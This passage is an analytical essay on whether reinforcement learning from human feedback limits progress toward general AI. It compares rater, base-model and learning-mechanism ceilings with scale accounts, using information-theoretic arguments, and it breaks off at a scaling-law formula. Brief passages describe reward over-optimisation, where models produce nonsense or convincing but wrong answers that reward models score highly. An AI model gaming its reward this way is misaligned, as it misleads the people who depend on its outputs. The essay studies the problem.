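# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a ceiling on the way to artificial general intelligence? The evidence, set against accounts based on scale

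## The ceiling claim, its rivals and what each predicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the system learns to produce outputs that the network scores highly. ChatGPT made the method widely known, and developers of language models still use it. Some researchers argue that a system trained this way cannot reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Others think the main barrier is model size, the supply of training data or the amount of computation used in training.

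The two camps often argue about different claims, partly because "RLHF is a ceiling" can mean at least three things. Readers need to know roughly how the training works to distinguish these meanings.

### How a language model learns from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, the network reads a very large body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this as ordinary likelihood fitting in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and training makes the observed passages as probable as possible.

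Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. All training after pretraining is called post-training. Tülu 3, an open model that has been post-trained, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

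RLHF for chat-style models follows a method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that the same person may give the same answer a different mark on a different day, a problem that rankings avoid.

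Liu and colleagues cite a simple comparison from a public dataset. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers the second answer.

The reward model turns such choices into a score. It is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

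$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. Those choices are noisy, since the raters Ouyang and colleagues employed agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose choices were not in the training data about 70% of the time.

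In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person labels anything at this point. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in. As Hanada explains, a model that trains too hard against it can end up with nonsense that still scores well, a failure called reward over-optimisation.

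Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this machinery but changes the source of the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is right. The check may compare the answer with a known solution, run a unit test on a program or pass a proof to a proof checker. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that in common RLVR set-ups people still contribute through the answer or test suite attached to each task, whereas preference training stores human judgement in an evaluator that can score any new answer.

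### Silver and Sutton's argument

The term "ceiling" in this debate comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anybody has seen what it leads to. Relying on this, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

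The pipeline shows why this might be so. Suppose that treatment plan B works better than plan A, but doctors reading the two plans prefer A. The reward model learns to score A higher, and reinforcement learning then leads the language model to produce more plans like A and fewer like B. Hiring more doctors who share this preference does not help, and neither does a more accurate reward model, because it would only predict the doctors' mistaken preference more accurately.

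As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are measured from the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist from tensile strength. Human reports also count if people give them after experiencing the consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, and someone who has taken a pill for a headache can say whether it worked. Silver and Sutton expect such reports to train a better assistant than the judgments of an expert who assesses the recipe or treatment in advance.

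Silver and Sutton thus distinguish feedback given before seeing an action's results from feedback given after, whether it comes from a person or a machine. By this test, a programmer who runs a model's bug fix and then clicks "thumbs up" supplies a grounded reward, while a contractor who only reads the fix does not. Some RLVR also looks doubtful, because an answer key records what some expert believed, whereas a unit test executes the program. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' errors. They suggest that an agent trained this way 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits. They still want human wishes to guide the agent. In their proposed scheme, a user says "improve my fitness", a network selects and combines the relevant measurements into a reward, and the user's satisfaction corrects that network over time.

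The essay makes a weaker and a stronger version of its claim. The weaker version, in the passage on rewards, is qualified by "usually" and concerns strategies that raters undervalue. The stronger version, in a later passage, is that agents trained in the human-centred way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge at all. This does not follow, because a person who would never have found a short proof or a good joke can often recognise one, and a comparison requires only recognition. The argument supports a limit at what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do themselves.

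Silver and Sutton are writing about superhuman ability, whereas AGI as defined above only has to match people. If raters can recognise work as good as the best people produce, a ceiling set by what raters can recognise would not by itself rule out AGI. The ceiling claim applies to AGI only with a further premise, for instance that the full range of human cognitive tasks includes making discoveries that one's contemporaries would have rated poorly. That premise is reasonable, since scientists sometimes make such discoveries, but it needs to be stated.

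### Three claims under one name

The rater ceiling is the claim that a model trained on human judgements cannot learn to do better than its raters can recognise. According to Hanada, labellers may mark down a correct answer they cannot follow and give a high mark to a wrong answer that looks convincing. This differs from reward over-optimisation, where the reward model departs from the raters, because the problem remains even if the reward model copies the raters perfectly. The claim applies to RLHF, not to RLVR with a sound checker.

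The base-model ceiling is the claim that post-training only makes more likely what the base model could already produce. The reasoning is that these algorithms learn from the model's own attempts, so if a correct solution turns up once in a million attempts and training draws a few dozen, no attempt earns the reward and there is nothing to reinforce. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had very many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning is "bounded by the base model". They restrict this conclusion to current methods, and their evidence is about RLVR, although people sometimes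 quote it against RLHF.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds with a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. This refutes the broad claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its base abilities. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that reward alone cannot do so, because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher and the reward only consolidated them.

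Lambert's elicitation theory is a moderate version of the claim, in which the base model sets most of the potential and post-training draws it out. One small open model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But Lambert now thinks the theory probably applies only to light post-training, not to the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models.

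The idea of a base-model ceiling gives critics of RLHF little support. If pretraining fixes what a model can do, a more capable model requires better pretraining, which in practice has meant more parameters, data and compute. Anyone who accepts this ceiling has therefore accepted a scale account, and should expect little from replacing human judgements with grounded rewards.

The learning-mechanism ceiling is the claim that current training leaves out an ability, such as learning continually from one's own experience, that neither better rewards nor more scale provides. Sutton defended it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel sums up the position as saying that language models cannot learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture "no matter how much we scale". Sutton used John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, "the computational part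 of the ability to achieve goals", not a definition of AGI. By that standard, a system that does not change in response to unexpected events is deficient, however much knowledge it contains.

Patel objected that models do adapt within a conversation, for example when they abandon a wrong approach to a mathematical problem and start again. Sutton's answer is that nothing lasting changes. "Their weights never change," he said on Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed, a former student who co-founded a company with Sutton, called this an algorithmic gap. Updating a whole network on a single new example damages what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Javed conceded that the coding tool Cursor does update its autocomplete model, using large batches of data from many users, but he considers this a very inefficient way to teach one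 model one thing.

Grounded rewards alone would not close this gap. Even a model trained with a perfect proof checker stops learning when its developer releases it. In their essay, Silver and Sutton call for both grounded rewards and agents that learn over a lifetime, which is one reason readers confuse the two claims.

### Parameters, data and compute

On the parameter account, present models are too small to contain the skills in question. Hanada recounts an early experiment that fits this account. Training on written instructions made models of 68 and 137 billion parameters better at kinds of task they had not practised, but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse at them, perhaps because the small models used all their capacity on the practice tasks. The usual counterexample is from Ouyang and colleagues, whose raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with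 human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the raters were judging how well each model served ordinary customer requests, and a small model can serve those requests better than a large one without being able to solve harder problems.

According to the data account, the supply of good text is running out. Silver and Sutton say that most of the high-quality sources that could improve a strong model have already been used in training or soon will be. Models can write new text, but somebody has to decide which of it is worth learning from. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) concludes that the data wall is a shortage of trustworthy reward, not text. If that is right, the data account and the rater ceiling describe the same obstacle. Javed similarly objects that human experts have to choose the synthetic data, so their expertise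 becomes the bottleneck.

On the compute account, general methods improve as training uses more arithmetic operations, and the remaining distance to AGI is mostly a matter of more operations. Its supporters often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Sutton, which argues that methods that scale with computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton thinks language models illustrate both sides of this lesson, because they use enormous computation but also depend on a finite stock of human text that will eventually hold them back. Compute is hard to separate from the other two quantities, since a larger model and a longer text both require more operations, and scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error, relate all three.

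### Where the predictions differ

The accounts become testable once we work out what each predicts if a single thing changes. In the table, a change of reward means replacing raters' judgements with a grounded reward or an automatic check. The entries are inferred from each account, not quoted from its supporters.

| Account | (a) The model grows, the reward stays fixed | (b) The reward changes, the model stays fixed | (c) Raters cannot judge the task |
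|---|---|---|---|
| Rater ceiling | Gains stop at what raters can recognise; after that the model gets better at looking right | Performance can pass the raters' level | Training yields convincing answers, with no reliable gain in correct ones |
| Base-model ceiling | The limit rises with the base model | More success at the first attempt, no new problems solved over many attempts | The outcome depends on whether the base model already produces correct answers |
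| Learning-mechanism ceiling | A more knowledgeable model that still learns nothing lasting after release | Better results on the training tasks, the same failure to learn after release | Raters are beside the point; the model fails where it would have to learn as it goes |
| Parameters | Steady gains, hard tasks included | Small gains, bounded by the model's capacity | Larger models improve anyway |
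| Data | Gains fade unless the data grow too | Gains only if the new reward makes self-generated data usable | Performance follows the amount of relevant data |
| Compute | Gains, if training compute rises with size | Little change at equal compute | Performance rises with compute |

Column (b) gives the cleanest test of the rater ceiling against the parameter account, because one predicts a large effect and the other a small one. It separates the rater ceiling from the data account less well, for the reason *Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives. Distinguishing the base-model ceiling from the rater ceiling requires measuring success both on the first attempt and over many attempts, and few published benchmark scores include both.

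Column (c) matters most for AGI and is the hardest to fill with evidence, because no one can tell whether a model is right if no one can judge its answers. Researchers get around this by choosing tasks where the experimenters know the answer but the raters don't, or where the answer becomes known later. Whether results from such tasks carry over to questions that no one can answer yet is open to dispute.

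### RLHF alone and RLHF as one ingredient

All this applies differently to two kinds of model. The first kind is trained only with pretraining, human demonstrations and RLHF, and the standard example is InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022). The second kind uses RLHF as one stage among others. According to Lambert's lecture slides, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), developers added RLVR in 2024, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning became central with DeepSeek R1 in 2025, and several developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one in 2026. The slides reproduce a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The estimate does not divide the 55% between human feedback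 and automatic checks.

The rater ceiling could therefore hold for a model trained only by RLHF after pretraining, but not for one that also had other kinds of training. A frontier model that proves a new theorem does not refute the ceiling if it gained that ability from training with a proof checker. Nor does an RLHF stage in a model's training give any reason to think the whole model is limited to its raters' level.

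Human judgement still sets the reward in part of the newer training. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning on tasks without an automatic check relies heavily on other language models as graders. These graders typically apply criteria that people wrote or preferences that people expressed, before any consequence is known. If the rater ceiling holds there, mixed training should produce models that are far better than people at tasks with an automatic check but remain near the raters' level at other tasks. It is unknown, however, whether skills learned on checked tasks transfer to the rest. A model that learned to catch its own errors in checked mathematics may also catch them in legal or historical argument. If so, the ceiling would fail for mixed training even in fields without an automatic check.

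## What mathematical analysis shows about learning from human judgements

The training objective of RLHF can be solved mathematically, and the solution describes the model that perfect training would produce. Any limit on that model comes from the reward and the starting model, so better algorithms would not remove it. Two recent papers use information theory to argue that human feedback imposes such a limit, whatever the size of the model or dataset. Each paper contains a sound argument but claims more than it proves.

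### The best model the objective allows

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ (in practice this is usually the base model after it has imitated some human demonstrations), and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability after training. RLHF looks for the distribution $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

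The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used the same formula to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method has the same optimum, so any limit that the raters impose still applies.

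The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability one in a million. Raters recognise it, so it earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. Training multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Reaching a probability of 50% takes a factor of about a million, which requires a $\beta$ of about 0.072. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is then about 6.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). To reach 99%, $\beta$ must fall to about 0.054, and the divergence grows to 13.6 nats.

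Suppose that raters cannot tell the correct answer from the others. All the scores are then equal, the factor is $e^0 = 1$, and the odds stay at one to a million however small $\beta$ is. If raters prefer a wrong answer, as with the doctors who favour the worse treatment plan, training lowers the odds of the right one. At a $\beta$ of 0.072, a score gap of 1 in favour of the worse plan cuts the odds of the better plan by a factor of a million. Training can still favour correct answers by accident if they happen to be clearer, because raters who cannot judge correctness may still like clear writing.

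The formula gives the base-model ceiling only limited support. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, but a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so the optimum excludes very little. The difficulty is reaching the optimum, because training draws too few attempts to find a one-in-a-million answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so the optimum, which is the target of training, is an updated belief. This separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, and a developer can fail at either. The rater ceiling is a claim about the target, so better sampling cannot remove it.

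The formula holds whether or not the raters could have written the answer themselves. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it happens even if the reward is perfect. The limit for RLHF is therefore the answer that raters would score highest among all those the model could produce. This agrees with the weaker version of Silver and Sutton's claim, about strategies that raters undervalue, and contradicts the stronger one. The algebra is the same for RLVR, where the highest-scoring answers are those that pass the check.

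### How much a comparison tells the learner

So far we have taken the scores as given. RLHF infers them from human comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred. Statisticians have used this model since 1952 to rank items from paired contests. Because only the gap matters, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimum of the training, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. A comparison between two wrong answers therefore still has a winner, and the label does not show that both are wrong.

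A rater's choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries the full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the rater never makes a mistake. If the rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, the choice carries about 0.19 bits. At 60% it carries about 0.03 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calculated how much information real choices carry, using data from an existing experiment. In it, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to decide, which RLHF datasets usually omit, carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference.

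A ranking carries more information than a single comparison, though less than the number of comparisons it yields suggests. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them provides at most 18.5 bits, even though it yields 36 pairwise comparisons. If each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT reward data had a perfect ranking of nine answers, the whole set would hold about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model chemistry, but plenty for selecting among things the base model can already do, since picking out one answer in a million takes only 20 bits. This fits Lambert's view that light post-training mostly draws out abilities from pretraining.

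However, an upper limit on the information a learner receives does not translate directly into an upper limit on its ability. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) mentions Sudoku as an example. The printed numbers already determine the solution, so filling in another square adds no information, yet it makes the rest easier to solve. Similarly, a learner with little feedback and a lot of computation may work out consequences that the raters never saw.

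### Cao's lower bound on error

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) treats the person who gives feedback as a communication channel with two stages. The person compresses what they really want from the system into a judgement, then expresses that judgement as a signal such as a click. Information lost at either stage never reaches the learner, so the amount that arrives is at most the capacity of the narrower stage, $C$.

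Suppose that there are $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own correct response, and that the learner's loss is 0 for the correct response and 1 for any other. With $C$ in bits, Cao's bound on the average loss, or risk, becomes

$$\text{risk} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

For other kinds of loss, the right-hand side is multiplied by the smallest loss that a mistaken target can cause.

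An example with 1,024 targets shows where the formula comes from. Picking one of them takes 10 bits. If the feedback supplies at most 3, at least 7 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a learner who errs with probability $p$ can have at most about $1 + 10p$ bits of uncertainty left. One bit covers whether the guess was wrong, and if it was, up to 10 more cover which target was right. So $1 + 10p$ must be at least 7, and $p$ at least 0.6.

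The bound is close to the best possible in this case. If the person names the right target 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the feedback carries about 3 bits and the learner's risk is 0.6. For other channels, the bound is far below the lowest risk the learner can achieve. If the person can only press one of eight buttons, which is also 3 bits, the learner can be right for at most 8 of the 1,024 targets, so its risk is above 0.99.

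The size of the dataset does not appear in Cao's bound because the setup gives each target a single feedback signal. Cao infers that adding labels alone cannot bring the risk below the bound, but this does not hold when a target can have several labels. If the channel that is right 40% of the time gives ten signals about the same target, with independent errors, the correct name will usually come up several times while the wrong names scatter over the other 1,023 targets. A learner who picks the most frequent name then errs less than 5% of the time. In the formula, three independent signals of 3 bits each can supply 9 bits, which is enough to bring the bound to zero. Cao's upper bound on error also lets information add up across samples, with $m$ samples carrying up to $m$ times the capacity, although there each sample has a fresh target.

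Whether capacity accumulates depends on whether the judgement is repeated or only the report of it. If someone makes up their mind once and reports that judgement a hundred times, the repetition removes slips in reporting but adds nothing about the target, so the floor remains. If each label comes from a fresh judgement with its own independent errors, the information adds up. Cao's conclusion therefore applies to misjudgements that persist across labels, not to ordinary noise.

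Xing derives a version of the Fano bound that handles repeated labels explicitly, replacing $C$ with a sum of the information in each label. In Xing's model, the log odds of a rater choosing the better answer are the true difference in quality multiplied by an attention factor, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. Cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly a hundred. If a rater picks the better of two answers 52.5% of the time, identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion about full rankings. The number of rankings needed to recover the true order grows with the inverse square of the gap in quality, so halving the gap quadruples it, but it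 stays finite as long as the gap affects the rankings at all.

Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that takes an hour to find. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality. According to Xing, larger reward models and more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases, because the labels are consistent with both.

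Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. About 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's defect is easy to see. B's large margin over C raises its fitted score above A's, and unlimited data would not correct this. Counting the majority preference for each pair gives the right order, but fitting a single score to each option loses that information.

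Real votes show only a mild form of this problem. Xing examined 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Giving each model a single score could not fully account for the win rates (p = 0.008), but the best set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison. The votes came from many users and covered many prompts, so differences in taste or topic could have produced the same pattern.

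### Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes a broader claim, covering any learner whose information about the truth comes entirely through people, whether as labels, rankings, demonstrations or text. Its main theorem is that such a learner will still have some avoidable error even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

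The theorem compares two kinds of risk. $R^*(f)$ is the error of a model $f$ measured against the truth, and $R_H(f)$ is its error measured against the human signal. Training minimises $R_H$. The floor is the extra true error of the best model that this training could deliver:

$$\gamma_H = \min_{f \text{ minimises } R_H} \big( R^*(f) - R^*_{\text{best}} \big)$$

The proof assumes that all information about the truth passes through people, that training reaches the minimum of $R_H$, and that $\gamma_H$ is greater than zero. The last assumption, Assumption 3, is already the conclusion. The proof adds that a learner that converges to the minimisers of $R_H$ inherits their error, which is true but unsurprising. Whether human feedback has an error floor depends on whether $\gamma_H$ is positive for real raters, which the theorem cannot establish.

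Lost information alone does not make $\gamma_H$ positive, although the abstract suggests it does. If raters answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with random errors, each label loses about 97% of the information. Yet the model that best predicts the raters always gives the true answer, because that is the most common response to every question, so $\gamma_H$ is zero in this case. Rodriguez Dominguez lists annotation noise as one source of the floor, but noise of this kind only slows learning.

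The paper restates the result in six mathematical frameworks, and the one for RLHF, Theorem 7, is false as stated. It writes the utility that raters reward as the true utility plus a bias:

$$U_H = U^* + B$$

According to the theorem, if $B$ varies at all between policies (ways for the model to behave), the policy that maximises $U_H$ must have lower true utility than the best one. The case where $B$ equals $U^*$ is a counterexample. The bias varies, but the raters' utility is twice the true utility, so the same policy maximises both. Three plans worth 1, 2 and 3 would get scores of 2, 4 and 6. In RLHF, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

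The proof contains an error. Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that the raters' favourite policy is as good as the truly best one, and correctly deduces that the bias towards the favourite is at least as large as the bias towards the best. The proof then extends this to all policies by symmetry to conclude that the bias must be constant. That step does not follow, because the deduction relied on both policies being optimal. A correct version would need a bias large enough to change the winner. For example, if plan B is worth 3 and plan A is worth 2, raters with a bias of 0.5 towards A still prefer B, but raters with a bias of 1.5 prefer A.

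One of the other five versions is more useful: if two possible truths would lead raters to give exactly the same labels, no learner that depends on those labels can tell which truth holds. It can only guess, and its error rate will be at least the probability of the less likely truth. This is the same situation as Xing's zero attention and the unchanged odds in the RLHF formula. It is a real ceiling, but only for questions where the raters' labels would be the same whichever answer were true. The premise that everything comes through human judgement is also doubtful for language models, because their pretraining text includes measurements, program outputs and game results that people recorded but did not decide.

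Rodriguez Dominguez also proves that the lower bound on error falls or stays the same when a non-human signal, such as the outcome of running a program, adds information about the truth that the human signal lacks. If the extra signal settles everything that people leave open, the bound disappears. A second model that only reworks the human labels can reduce noise but adds no new information about the truth. The result is a formal version of the case for grounded rewards, and it fits the view that a frontier model trained partly with RLVR is no longer subject to the rater ceiling on tasks whose results can be checked. Because the result concerns bounds, it does not guarantee that training will use the extra signal well.

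The paper's experiments give this limited support. They test how well a score picks the better of two answers, and don't train a language model with reinforcement learning. On school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, a reward model trained on human preferences picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time. Giving half the weight to an automatic answer check raised this to 98.3%. The check alone scored 100%, which was almost guaranteed because it uses the answer key. On ordinary preference data, every score in the paper was below 50%, which is worse than chance, so small differences between the reward models are weak evidence for or against a structural limit.

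### Judging can be easier than producing

Defenders of RLHF have two main replies to the ceiling argument, and both accept that the learner gets no information beyond what the raters supply. One is that judging an answer often takes less skill than producing it, a point that also counts against Silver and Sutton's stronger claim. A Sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve, but its solution can be checked in a minute. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

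Swamy and colleagues looked for this effect in RLHF. A reward model can only lose information about the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling more answers from the language model creates no new human preferences. They prove that training a reward model and then optimising the language model against it produces the same model as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons, provided that the language model and the reward model can represent the same scoring rules and the optimisation is exact. In practice, however, the two-stage procedure does better.

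To find out why, they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the language model trained on the best and worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than with direct fitting, and this held for different amounts of data. Several proposed explanations failed further tests. The remaining one was that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. On this explanation, reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models whose summaries score well under some simple rule.

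If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is no simpler than producing. The experimenters tried two such cases. When the summaries were two words long, the gain shrank to about one percentage point at most. There was no gain when summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. A judge would then have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. A reward model much smaller than the language model also picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which again suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

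These results explain how RLHF can get more out of a set of comparisons than direct fitting does. They are not evidence that RLHF can exceed the limit of what raters recognise, because the judge's preferences were the standard throughout. Summaries are also easy to judge, whereas finding a subtle bug or the flaw in a persuasive but false argument may take as much skill as doing the work properly. Experiments in which the supervisor is weaker than the model test such cases more directly.

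Raters also have to be more reliable at telling right answers from wrong ones when a problem is harder for the base model. In the earlier example, the correct answer has a base probability of one in a million. If raters always accept it but also accept 1% of wrong answers, training that puts all its weight on accepted answers would produce about 10,000 wrong answers for each right one. For the correct answer to reach 50%, raters could accept no more than about one in a million wrong answers. Optimising against a reward model adds that model's own mistakes to those of the raters, an effect called reward over-optimisation that experimenters have measured directly.

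### Averaging the errors of many raters

The other reply is that a group of raters can be more reliable than any of its members. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The effect is just as strong when correct answers are rare. If three raters are each fooled by 1% of wrong answers, independently, only one wrong answer in a million fools all three. Requiring all three to agree would raise the probability of the correct answer in the last example to 50%.

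Developers can benefit without asking 101 people the same question, because the reward model fits one function to the choices of many raters on many related prompts, which averages their errors. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preferences the reward model has learned. A 60–40 preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between scores. With $\beta$ at 0.072, that gap multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 270, so a slight majority among raters becomes a near certainty in the model, even when the majority is mistaken.

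*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the averaging effect in chess. Its models learned to imitate moves from games by players below a certain rating, without RLHF, so the result doesn't show what human feedback does. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that samples moves in proportion to how often the players made them cannot beat the best of those players. A model that nearly always picks its most probable move acts like a majority vote, which removes blunders that only a few players would make. Picking moves this way, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

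A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a lack of diversity in its data, since a vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call improvement through voting skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection and skill generalisation. Selection could matter for RLHF if a reward model learned to follow chemists on chemistry and lawyers on law. It would be a better judge than any single rater, even without averaging.

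Errors that raters share limit how much adding raters can improve the majority's accuracy. Suppose that everyone falls for the same misconception on 20% of questions, and that on the rest each rater is independently right 75% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But the majority of 101 raters is now right on only about 80% of questions, because it gets almost all of the easier ones right and all of the others wrong. A million raters would do no better. Measuring individual accuracy cannot distinguish this case from the one where all errors are independent and the majority reaches 98%.

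Agreement between raters does not show that their judgements are correct, because raters can share a misconception. Comparison with a better-informed judge can help, if one exists. Some shared errors are quite likely. Xing notes that people with limited time rely on features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length and confidence, and these mislead different raters in the same direction. Raters who live at the same time also tend to share its scientific mistakes. For example, Silver and Sutton's agent from 5,000 years ago would have learned about spirits whether it was taught by one expert or by a panel of 101.

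## Measurements of parameters, data and compute as limits

The scale accounts rest mainly on measurements of pretraining. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each model's prediction error, and fit a formula to the results. The formula has no term for human judgement, so it cannot test whether human raters impose a ceiling, but it can help to estimate when a shortage of parameters, data or compute would stop pretraining from improving. Training with human preferences and training with automatic checks follow their own scaling curves.

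### The scaling law

These formulas predict the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average over a large body of text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, for the right token. Most later work uses the form that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

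$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

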